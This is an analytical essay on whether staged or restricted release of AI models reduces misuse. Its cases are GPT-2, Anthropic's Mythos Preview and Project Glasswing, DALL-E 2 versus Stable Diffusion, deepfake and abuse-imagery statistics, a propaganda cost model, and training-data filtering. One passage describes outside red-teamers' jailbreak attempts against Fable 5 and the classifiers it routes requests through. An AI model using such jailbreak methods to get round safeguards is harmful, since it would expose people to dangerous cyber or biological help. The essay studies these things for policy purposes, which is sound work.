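In November 2019 OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), but no code or instructions for doing this, and no actual cases.

How much this means depends on who was misusing the model and where OpenAI looked. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish people with few skills and resources, people with moderate programming ability, and highly skilled, well-funded groups such as those working for governments. OpenAI's staff monitored public forums, where the less skilled might ask for help or show off, and talk of misuse there had declined by the time the medium model came out in May. Well-funded groups are the most able to misuse a language model and have no reason to discuss it in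 public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that these groups are harder to observe, even with help from experts.

A little arithmetic shows the difference. Let *d* be the chance that monitoring would notice misuse if it were happening. If monitors never raise false alarms, then finding nothing changes the odds of misuse like this:

odds afterwards = odds before × (1 − *d*)

Finding no misuse can be useful evidence about amateurs but almost no evidence about a state's propaganda office, if monitoring is much less likely to detect the office. Nobody measured how much misuse OpenAI would have caught, so the percentages in this example are invented. Someone might start by assuming a 50% chance of misuse by each group. If monitoring would notice amateurs 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance of amateur misuse to 17%. If it would notice the propaganda office only 20% of the time,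 finding nothing lowers the chance of misuse by that office only to 44%.

OpenAI's research on detection weakens the finding further. Readers believed most of GPT-2's text, and the best detector was too inaccurate to use alone, so a competent spammer could have posted the model's output without anyone recognising it. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Even if there really was no misuse, the reason could be either that OpenAI withheld the full model or that the model was not dangerous. For most of the period, OpenAI monitored only the smaller models, so it could not see what people would have done with the full one. If withholding the model prevented misuse, misuse should have appeared once people could get a full-size model. The Brown copy's weights were public for roughly ten weeks before OpenAI's November statement, and OpenAI still saw no misuse. But ten weeks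 is a short test, especially if Ovadya and Whittlestone are right that misusers take years to make routine use of a capability.

Legitimate developers were much faster. In May 2019 Adam King launched Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could try the newly released models without technical skill. By July a tool called Deep TabNine was using GPT-2 to complete programmers' code. Amateurs had a convenient interface to the medium model and still did not misuse it, probably because it offered them little. OpenAI had said in February that even the full model took a few tries to produce a good sample, and that about half its samples on familiar topics were reasonable. In November OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent.

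On balance, the record suggests that people overestimated the immediate danger of GPT-2, and it gives little support to the claim that the delay prevented harm. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes the absence of the feared harms partly to the alternatives available by November. Those alternatives explain why OpenAI's final release added little risk, but not why people did not misuse the alternatives themselves.

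Jack Clark wrote in 2024 that both the timing and the severity of a future risk are hard to predict (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Clark was thinking mainly of laws, but a developer deciding how long to delay a release faces the same difficulty, because it must choose before anyone knows how soon the danger will come.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Clark left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, which withheld its own model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine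 running it.

OpenAI mostly had to imagine how people would misuse GPT-2, whereas Anthropic could directly test Mythos Preview's dangerous ability to exploit software flaws. The Decoder reports one test on flaws in Firefox 147. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Participants used the model through Anthropic's own API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic never published the weights, so this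 was a staged release of a hosted model.

Some people suspected, as they had in 2019, that the caution was marketing. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, records this view. The software developer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but expected the caution to be justified in this case. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, had independently noticed that AI-generated security reports had suddenly gone from mostly worthless to useful.

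His observation supports Anthropic's account of the danger, but it also makes it harder to estimate what Mythos Preview added, because other models were evidently finding real flaws too. The emphasis was different when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, with concern about models' own conduct as well as misuse by others. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the decision amid a push to slow increasingly autonomous systems until safety measures catch up.

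### What the defenders found and fixed

By 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. These figures come from a progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

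Firefox is the clearest case of time well used. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes the browser's developer, Mozilla, on the results. An earlier collaboration using Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had identified with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla had therefore fixed these flaws before the public could use a model of this strength.

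The comparison of 271 with 22 probably overstates the difference between the two models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits other AI models with some of the security work. Mozilla's team had also been searching for bugs with AI since February and had probably become better at it by April.

Other companies also sped up. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many software patches as usual, and Anthropic reports that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies own their code and employ people to repair it.

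Much of the internet also depends on open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 of them and asked six security firms to check the model's findings. The counts of serious flaws below are from 22 May.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked and real | 1,587 |
| Checked and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
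| Anthropic had reported to the projects | 530 |
| The projects had patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed: 90.6% of those that people checked were real. It was less reliable about severity, which the checkers confirmed in 62.4% of cases. (The 530 reports include some flaws that Anthropic sent without a separate check because the maintainers had asked for them.)

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic gives several reasons. Many reports were recent, and developers conventionally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Some projects had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. But maintainers were also short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

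One of the patched flaws shows how a restricted programme can protect people outside it. Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt connections. An attacker could have used the forgery to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. After the library's maintainers fixed the flaw, every manufacturer and user who installed the update benefited, with or without access to Mythos Preview.

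Firefox fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that software flaws are a favourable case for defenders. Judging by the open-source figures, though, defenders may lack the people to act on so many discoveries at once, even when each flaw has a known remedy. After six weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic thought that checking, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress.

The number of attacks the programme prevented is unknown. The delay helped only where an attacker would otherwise have exploited a flaw before it was patched, and some of these flaws might have gone unnoticed for years more. Defenders could have found others with publicly available models. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own companies' code. Still, the programme's defenders, unlike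 GPT-2's partners, produced repairs that keep working after the restriction ends.

### What changed before Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries including power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The programme was reaching about 200 organisations, at most a few in every thousand of those. Anthropic also wrote that it did not yet have the safeguards a general release required and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

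One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, for everyone, saying its new safeguards were strong enough to allow this. It also offered vetted defenders the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing reflected greater confidence in the safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Nolan also notes that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before.

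The main change was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or when someone appears to be collecting answers to train a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but reported that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so it could recognise attacks spread over many requests.

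Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. An outside partner tested Fable 5 with single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, and the model complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a brief period of testing. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it could catch people using them.

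These grounds for release are much more specific than those OpenAI gave in 2019, although they are mostly the developer's own tests. They concern what users could do with Fable 5, and Anthropic did not make the launch depend on how many flaws the defenders had repaired. On 7 June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) showed that open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

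Fable 5 gives the public most of the model's other abilities, while the strongest hacking ability stays with vetted users. If the safeguards work, the defenders did not need to finish their work before its release. This staging by feature can continue indefinitely. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single group of Glasswing partners with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply. Every part of the arrangement, from the classifiers to the 30-day records, depends on the model running on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so publishing the weights would have ended the defenders' head start on the day of release.

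It may end anyway when another developer releases a comparable model without such safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within six to twelve months, so as early as December 2026. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, including some that its other models had found, according to its running count (Anthropic, 2026). To its knowledge, the projects had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12%.

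A patch also protects only those who install it, and it can show an attacker where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows. An organisation that takes weeks to install updates gets little benefit from the extra months that Anthropic's restriction provided.

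## Whether one developer's restraint matters when another releases

OpenAI launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with filters and a waiting list. A little over four months later, Stability AI published the weights of a comparable model, Stable Diffusion. By then, people were reportedly already using a leaked copy to make fake nudes of celebrities. OpenAI's precautions seem to have worked for its own model, but they did not keep the capability out of circulation for long. Stability AI's share of the blame for later abuse is harder to judge, because regular counts of that abuse began only after the release.

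### From DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion

OpenAI first released DALL-E 2 to a small group of vetted testers. By 18 May they had made more than 3 million images, and OpenAI was about to add up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). On 20 July the company said it would invite up to a million people over the coming weeks (Michigan Public, 2022). It dropped the waiting list about five months after the launch, according to Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023).

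Stability AI moved much faster. Around 10 August it offered Stable Diffusion's weights to researchers who applied for them, just over a thousand people according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). It released the weights to everyone on 22 August, according to Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022).

The gate did not hold even for those 12 days. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records, under 17 August, that the model had reportedly leaked onto an anonymous message board, where users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. (The 12 days that other accounts give for the leak would put it at about the public release.)

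The replication lag was therefore a little over four months. But most people could use Stable Diffusion before DALL-E 2, because they could download Stable Diffusion in August and needed an invitation to use DALL-E 2 until about September.

OpenAI's publications had helped its competitors. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, describe how later image generators built on CLIP, a model linking text and images that OpenAI released in early 2021. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits insights from DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, and mentions training for about a month on a cluster of 4,000 specialised chips. As with GPT-2, OpenAI had withheld DALL-E 2's weights but published many of the ideas behind it, so a rival mainly needed skilled staff and computers.

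The two companies' safeguards differed at almost every point.

| | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 1.x |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Vetted testers, then a waiting list | Approved researchers for 12 days, then everyone |
| Training data | OpenAI filtered out sexual images | Loosely filtered web images, many of them sexual |
| Prompts | Filters for explicit requests and celebrities' names | No control over downloaded copies |
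| Outputs | Filter on OpenAI's computers | Filter that users could adjust or turn off |
| Rules for users | OpenAI could suspend accounts | A licence that Stability AI could not enforce in practice |
| Testing before release | Internal and independent attempts to provoke misuse | Beta tests, with no reported testing for NCII |

Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make intimate images of specific people, although researchers later got it to produce some sexual content despite its filters. Two days after Stable Diffusion's public release, Reddit banned three communities devoted to sexual images made with it.

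OpenAI used the DALL-E 2 preview to improve its filters. The Decoder reports that it first prevented testers from generating realistic faces, then allowed faces of invented people once it thought it could block those of public figures. These improvements made DALL-E 2 safer but did not protect anyone from misuse of Stable Diffusion. By contrast, Mozilla's repairs to Firefox before the release of Claude Fable 5 protect against attacks that use any company's model.

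Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, thought image generators would become common anyway. In The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*, he said it was paternalistic of many AI enthusiasts to distrust the public, and argued that free access would let people develop countermeasures. He was right that OpenAI could not keep image generators scarce, but in 2022 this was mainly because his own company released Stable Diffusion.

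### How much of the later abuse to attribute to the release

The longest series of figures cover child sexual abuse imagery. They come from NCMEC in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and gets it removed.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to NCMEC involving generative AI | 4,700 | 67,000 | 1.5 million, including 1.1 million from Amazon |
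| IWF reports with criminal AI imagery | 51 | 245 | – |
| Realistic AI images and videos found by the IWF | – | 7,063 | 8,029 |
| AI videos found by the IWF | – | 13 | 3,443 |

NCMEC began tracking AI in January 2023, and the IWF investigated its first reports of AI imagery that year, so neither organization's data can show what changed in August 2022.

Better detection probably explains part of the rise in NCMEC's figures. In October 2023 NCMEC gave online services a way to flag individual files as AI-generated, so 2024 was the first full year with that option. Services still miss most of this material. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that services flagged just over 11,000 files from 2023 to 2025, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. If services recognised more of what they already receive, the count could rise steeply without any increase in abuse.

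Even without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is uncertain. Another version of the NCMEC page gives more than 400,000 instead of about 330,000, because it lists many more reports that don't show how AI was involved.

**New reporting duties** for American services took effect in 2024 under the REPORT Act. According to Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025), NCMEC thinks these duties account for much of the increase in reports of online exploitation in early 2025. They probably explain less of the rise in AI imagery, since services already had to report abuse images they found.

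NCMEC's figures also tend to overrepresent hosted tools. A person running Stable Diffusion at home sends no prompts to a company that could report them, and is detected only if they share the results. The 30,000 reports in 2025 of people uploading files and typing prompts must have come mostly from services that could see both, so we can't use these figures to estimate what share of the abuse involved open weights.

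*How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), the IWF's study of a single dark-web forum, is better evidence about which tools people used. The IWF counted 20,254 AI images posted there in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 criminal under British law. Forum users overwhelmingly favoured an open model, while the IWF considered DALL-E's and Midjourney's safeguards highly effective against such imagery. This links much of the forum's material to open weights and suggests that hosted models' restrictions had turned these users away.

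The IWF's yearly totals are harder to interpret. One report can cover a page with a single image or hundreds, and the 245 reports in 2024 covered 7,644 images and a small number of videos. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* explains that analysts label an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggests that it is. As fakes become more realistic, analysts may record more of them as photographs.

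IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14% increase in AI child sexual abuse material in 2025, but still images appear to have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,050 to 4,600. Videos account for all the growth, which fits the spread of video generators. The 2022 release of an image model explains little of the growth directly.

Website traffic does not depend on reporting laws or on anyone recognising a fake. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery in September 2023 (cited by Kamachee and colleagues). This shows large demand, but one month cannot show a trend, and some visitors may have made no images. Advertising also brought people in, as spam links to these services had increased by more than 2,000% since the start of the year.

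**Easier interfaces** are the hardest cause to separate from open release. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth let people teach an image generator a person's appearance from three to five pictures. Volunteers built simple programs around Stable Diffusion, and dozens of undressing apps followed. A teenager could do little with the weights alone, but developers needed them to build many of these programs. If the harm required both the weights and the interfaces, removing either would have prevented most of it, and there is no sensible way to divide the blame into percentages.

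This evidence makes a fairly strong case that much of the early, personalised abuse relied on open weights. It does not show how much abuse Stability AI could have prevented by withholding the weights, because another developer might have published a similar model a few months later. Black Forest Labs did not release Flux, the best-known open rival, until August 2024. That gap suggests Stability AI's restraint might have delayed the abuse considerably, although other developers had less reason to train a competitor while Stable Diffusion was free.

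### Deepfake models before and after Flux

Hawkins and colleagues used two methods to count tools for depicting real people. They first used Civitai's API to list every model variant that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that almost all of these were meant to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people. The list contained 34,439 variants with 14,908,183 downloads, and four in five variants were LoRA adapters.

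These variants were uploaded by 2,804 users. One user uploaded 975 of them, and about half uploaded only one each. Not all the people depicted were celebrities in the usual sense, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

It is unclear how many of the variants people used for sexual images. Creators tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but they had a reason to avoid explicit labels because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate images to check. They also relied on creators to use the "Celebrity" tag correctly.

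For the second count, Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux and left out those with few downloads. They labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using their names and descriptions.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants depicting a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Civitai downloads of those variants | 759,049 | 721,705 |

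About 96% of the variants depicting real people were of women. Flux had been available for only about five months, yet its deepfake variants in this sample had been downloaded from Civitai nearly as many times as Stable Diffusion's had since the site opened in November 2022. Uploads tagged "Celebrity" jumped in August 2024, the month of Flux's release, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44.3% of the Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people.

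People had been able to make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion for two years, but many more made or downloaded deepfake tools once they had a better model that was cheap to adapt. This is evidence that a new open model can add risk even when an older one is already available.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. Civitai was growing anyway, and Flux's share of deepfakes may be higher partly because all its variants are recent. A fairer test would compare Flux variants with Stable Diffusion variants uploaded in the same months. Some people who adapted Flux would otherwise have adapted the older model.

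Wagner and Cetinic's separate study of Civitai supports the overall count. They found that about 15% of 221,304 adapters, or roughly 33,000, imitated particular people. The share of images that the site classified as unsuitable for general viewing rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Many of those images showed cartoons or invented people, so the increase does not measure NCII.

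### OpenAI's restricted voice model

In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and limited it to a small group of partners. But ElevenLabs, a start-up, had been offering voice cloning to the public since early 2023. And in January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice had told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary.

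Withholding Voice Engine could therefore prevent only the misuse that depended on its being better, cheaper or easier to get than the alternatives. That was probably a small share of voice-cloning misuse, but measuring it would require counting voice fraud by tool. The comparison with Stable Diffusion is imperfect because ElevenLabs ran a hosted service and could add checks or close accounts after a scandal. If all the leading voice companies had done so, OpenAI's restraint would have prevented more misuse.

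Cloned voices have since become part of political propaganda. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfaked celebrities* lists a September 2026 campaign against Democratic candidates for the US Senate that reportedly used cloned celebrity voices. Researchers attributed the campaign to a Russia-linked network.

### When a substitute cancels the effect

Musser's paper provides a way to calculate how much one company's restrictions cost a propagandist. It considers someone who wants to publish a large number of short social media posts. They can pay people to write them, use a hosted model whose provider looks for misuse, or download an open model. With either model, an employee reviews the outputs and posts the usable ones. The expected cost of *n* usable posts is:

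- written by people: *n* × *w*/*L*
- hosted model: (*n*/*p*₁) × (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC* + *Pλ*)
- open model: (*n*/*p*₂) × (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) + *FC*

*w* is the hourly wage, *L* is how many posts a person can write in an hour, and *α* is how many times faster it is to review a post than to write one. *IC* is the computing cost of one output. A fraction *p*₁ of the hosted model's outputs are usable, as are a fraction *p*₂ of the open model's. The hosted provider detects misuse with probability *λ* at each output, and each detection costs the propagandist *P*, mainly in staff time to set up a new account. *FC* is the fixed cost of setting up the open model.

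In Musser's middle estimates, a worker earns $5.47 an hour, writes 15 posts an hour and reviews posts six times as fast as they write them. Computing costs about one cent per output, and each detection costs $6.84. Reviewing and computing together therefore cost about seven cents per output. Suppose that 75% of the hosted model's outputs and 70% of the open model's are usable, that the provider detects misuse once per 100 outputs, and that setting up the open model costs nothing.

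| Method | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|
| People write everything | $3.65 million |
| Hosted model, no monitoring | $0.94 million |
| Hosted model, with monitoring | $1.86 million |
| Open model | $1.01 million |

If there is no open model, monitoring adds about $910,000 to the propagandist's costs. That is not enough to make them go back to human writers, which would take a detection rate of about 3%. If the open model is available, they switch to it and pay only about $70,000 more than they would for an unmonitored hosted model, so the open model cancels more than nine-tenths of the cost increase from monitoring.

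If the open model were much worse, with only 30% of its outputs usable, the same campaign would cost $2.36 million with it. The propagandist would then stay with the hosted model and pay the full cost of monitoring. A developer's restraint therefore matters most while its model is much better than any model people can download.

Musser tested the formulas with 10,000 random combinations of inputs. If the open model is 90% as reliable as the hosted one, and both produce usable text more than half the time, monitoring can add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. (Musser also gives an average of $740,000 for models with reliabilities of 75% and 70%, but that does not follow from the formulas. They give about $70,000 with the middle estimates, as above, and about $100,000 on average across the random combinations.)

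The wages and writing speeds come from a few news reports and job advertisements, almost all about Russian operations. The calculation also leaves out the cost of maintaining fake accounts, which may be higher than the cost of writing.

Musser's results also complicate EleutherAI's argument that the most dangerous actors could pay for their own model. In one scenario, a propagandist can either use monitored hosted models or train a private model for $4.6 million. Training saves money only for campaigns of about 310 million posts or more. The largest national totals in the inauthentic activity that Twitter disclosed for late 2018 to 2021 were about 17 million posts. One estimate puts the Chinese government's output at 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write them. Even a state that can afford to train a model may therefore have little reason to do so for propaganda. Published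 weights give it a cheap alternative, so restraint by all developers could achieve far more than restraint by one.

Propagandists do not always choose the cheapest tool. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, which suggests that their operators were using a hosted model and not checking its output. Musser estimates that fine-tuning an open model for $600 would already have been cheaper for campaigns of more than roughly 130,000 posts, if the hosted provider detected misuse once in every 1,000 outputs. Restrictions on a hosted model can still hinder people who don't look for an alternative.

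## Whether filtering training data before release lowers misuse

A developer can control what a model learns before publishing its weights, but not what people ask it for afterwards. In November 2022 Stability AI removed adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and people made very little adult content with that version. But the unfiltered version stayed available, and there is no evidence that misuse fell overall. Later experiments suggest that filtering can help prevent people from restoring some specialised knowledge to language models, but a little fine-tuning can undo the effect of filtering in image models.

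### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai. Stability AI trained the 1.x versions on lightly filtered web images. For 2.x, it removed adult content with a filter made by LAION, the group that compiled the images. The technical report on SDXL, released in July 2023, gives no details about adult images, but the researchers think the company went back to training on them after users complained.

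Researchers searched Civitai for content from each model generation, using three terms for nudity and adult material, and totaled the hits. They also counted the variants tagged as adult.

| | 1.x | 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult images in the training data | Lightly filtered | Filtered out | Not reported |
| Search hits for adult content | At least 179,345 | 128 | At least 300,000 |
| Variants tagged as adult | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
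| Adult variants for each other variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search. One of the 1.x searches exceeded that limit, and all three SDXL searches apparently reached it, so these totals can't show which of the two generations people used more for adult content. Both had far more results than 2.x.

The last row of the table helps to explain the gap. Dividing the number of adult variants by the ratios gives about 75,700 other variants for 1.x and only about 930 for 2.x. Version 1.x therefore had about 200 times as many adult variants as 2.x, but it also had about 80 times as many other variants. Version 2.x had roughly 1,100 variants in all, of which 186 were adult. With the same mix as 1.x, about 370 would have been. The adult share fell by about half, and the rest of the gap arose because people made far fewer variants of 2.x of any kind.

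The filter may be one reason for that. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who thought people had abandoned 2.0 because it could not make adult content. If those people would also have built ordinary variants and tools, the filter reduced those as well as the adult ones. The researchers acknowledge that changes in the model's design and the community's preferences may also have contributed.

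### What else changed in version 2

In the same release, Stability AI replaced the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that guide the image. The company's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* presents the new encoder, OpenCLIP, as a large improvement in image quality. But OpenCLIP responded differently to prompts, and many names of artists and celebrities no longer worked.

Emad Mostaque said that Stability AI had not deliberately removed artists. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he explains that OpenAI's encoder had learned from data with many artists and celebrities, while LAION's data had few. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, likewise attributes the reduction in adult content to the data filter and the weaker response to famous names to the encoder.

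This makes the comparison harder to apply to NCII. A model that doesn't recognise an actress's name is less useful for making fake nudes of her, even if its training data included plenty of nudity. A fall in celebrity deepfakes made with 2.x could therefore be due to the encoder as much as the filter.

Users with no interest in adult content also had reasons to dislike the new version. Willison (2022) called it a very different model and noted that many old prompting tricks had stopped working. The filter had also removed many innocent pictures of people, which Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports made it harder to generate people. For version 2.1, the company used a less aggressive filter that still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes.

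Anyone who disliked 2.x could keep using 1.5. Hawkins and colleagues found that people were still downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month around January 2025, over two years after the filtered version came out. One community that made adult images also planned to raise money to train unrestricted models. Mostaque pointed out that users could add adult content to 2.0 by fine-tuning it.

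A later study shows how long an old model can stay in use. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers 23,947 image models, collected from eight sites up to May 2026, whose creators advertised uses that model hosts prohibit or restrict. About three-quarters were for sexual content. Of the 22,135 that named a base model, 4,812 used Stable Diffusion 1.x or 2.x, and 12,696 used one of two families derived from SDXL. Civitai lists those two families separately from SDXL, so the table's count of 19,015 adult variants probably understates how many derive from SDXL.

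However, adult content is a rough proxy for abuse. Kamachee and colleagues report that one of the two SDXL families specialises in drawn characters, and only 935 of the models that Wang and colleagues collected were advertised for depicting real people.

### What would show that misuse fell

The filter could have lowered total misuse in two ways. Some people might have tried 2.0, failed to get what they wanted and given up. Others might have stayed with 1.5 but made fewer or less convincing fakes than an unfiltered 2.0 would have allowed. The second effect could be substantial. An unfiltered 2.0 might have caused a jump in deepfake variants like the one that followed Flux's release, in which case the filter delayed that jump by about eight months, until SDXL was released.

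Testing whether the filter lowered misuse would require counts of intimate fakes made with every tool, not just Stable Diffusion 2.x, from before and after November 2022. It would also require an estimate of how many there would have been if Stability AI had released the same model without the filter. Civitai can't provide the earlier counts, because it opened in the month that 2.0 came out. Older forums might, and a researcher could analyse their posts with the method that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used. It would still be hard to separate the filter's effect from that of the new encoder, which arrived at the same time.

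Interviews could answer a narrower question that the search counts leave open, which is whether people who tried Stable Diffusion 2.0 for adult images went back to 1.5 or gave up. If most went back, the filter did little beyond changing which model they used. If many gave up, it prevented some abuse even though an unfiltered model was still free to download.

### Wan 2.x and what video developers disclose

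Wan 2.x, a family of open-weight video generators from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the main counter-example. Alibaba states in one sentence of its technical report that it scored all the training data for inappropriate content and filtered it. Wan still became one of the leading open models for adult video.

Kamachee and colleagues studied ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face in October 2025. They searched for each family's name in three general Reddit communities and three adult ones, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. Wan's share of the total hits across the ten families was as follows.

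| Where they searched | Share of ordinary hits | Share of adult hits |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 16% | 40% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 41% | 62% |
| Videos on Civitai | 91% | 94% |

The last row is weak evidence about the filter, because people used Wan for nearly all the videos of either kind. The Reddit figures are stronger evidence against it, since Wan was two and a half times as prominent in the adult communities as in the general ones. Only Stable Video Diffusion, an older model from Stability AI, had a larger share of the adult hits on Reddit, at 46%.

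Alibaba has not published how strict its filter was or how much it removed, and it did not answer the researchers' questions. The filter may have missed a lot, or users may have used fine-tuning to restore what it removed. The second explanation would fit users' incentives, which differed between the two cases. People who disliked Stable Diffusion 2.0 had little reason to fine-tune it because they already had a good unfiltered model. Users had more reason to fine-tune Wan because it was one of the most popular video models.

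The other developers disclose even less about filtering. Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports and licences of all ten models for measures against adult content and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

| Measure | Models with some disclosure |
|---|---|
| Filtering adult content from training data | Wan 2.x, in one sentence; CogVideoX, by email only |
| Training the finished model to suppress adult content | None |
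| Testing whether the model makes adult content | Cosmos; CogVideoX, by email only |
| Testing again after harmful fine-tuning | None |
| Staged release | None |
| Licence terms against NCII | Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Stable Virtual Camera, Cosmos |

The researchers wrote to the developers of all ten video models, but only CogVideoX's developers replied. The researchers read only English material, so they may have missed some disclosures by developers based outside English-speaking countries. Still, the lack of disclosure makes it harder to find out whether filtering works. Unless people know which video models were trained on filtered data, they can't repeat even the imperfect comparison that was possible for Stable Diffusion.

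### Licences and filters that come with the weights

Half of the ten models have a licence that forbids NCII, which makes licence terms the most common measure in the table. They also take the least work, since the developer only has to write them. But to enforce them, the developer would have to find out who broke them, and it cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers.

Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections against NCII, yet the model had the largest share of hits in the adult Reddit communities. Those hits cover all kinds of adult content, so they don't prove that anyone broke the licence. Hosts' rules are also weak when nobody checks compliance. Hugging Face forbids content that depicts people without their explicit consent, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 variants there for depicting real people, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned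 consent.

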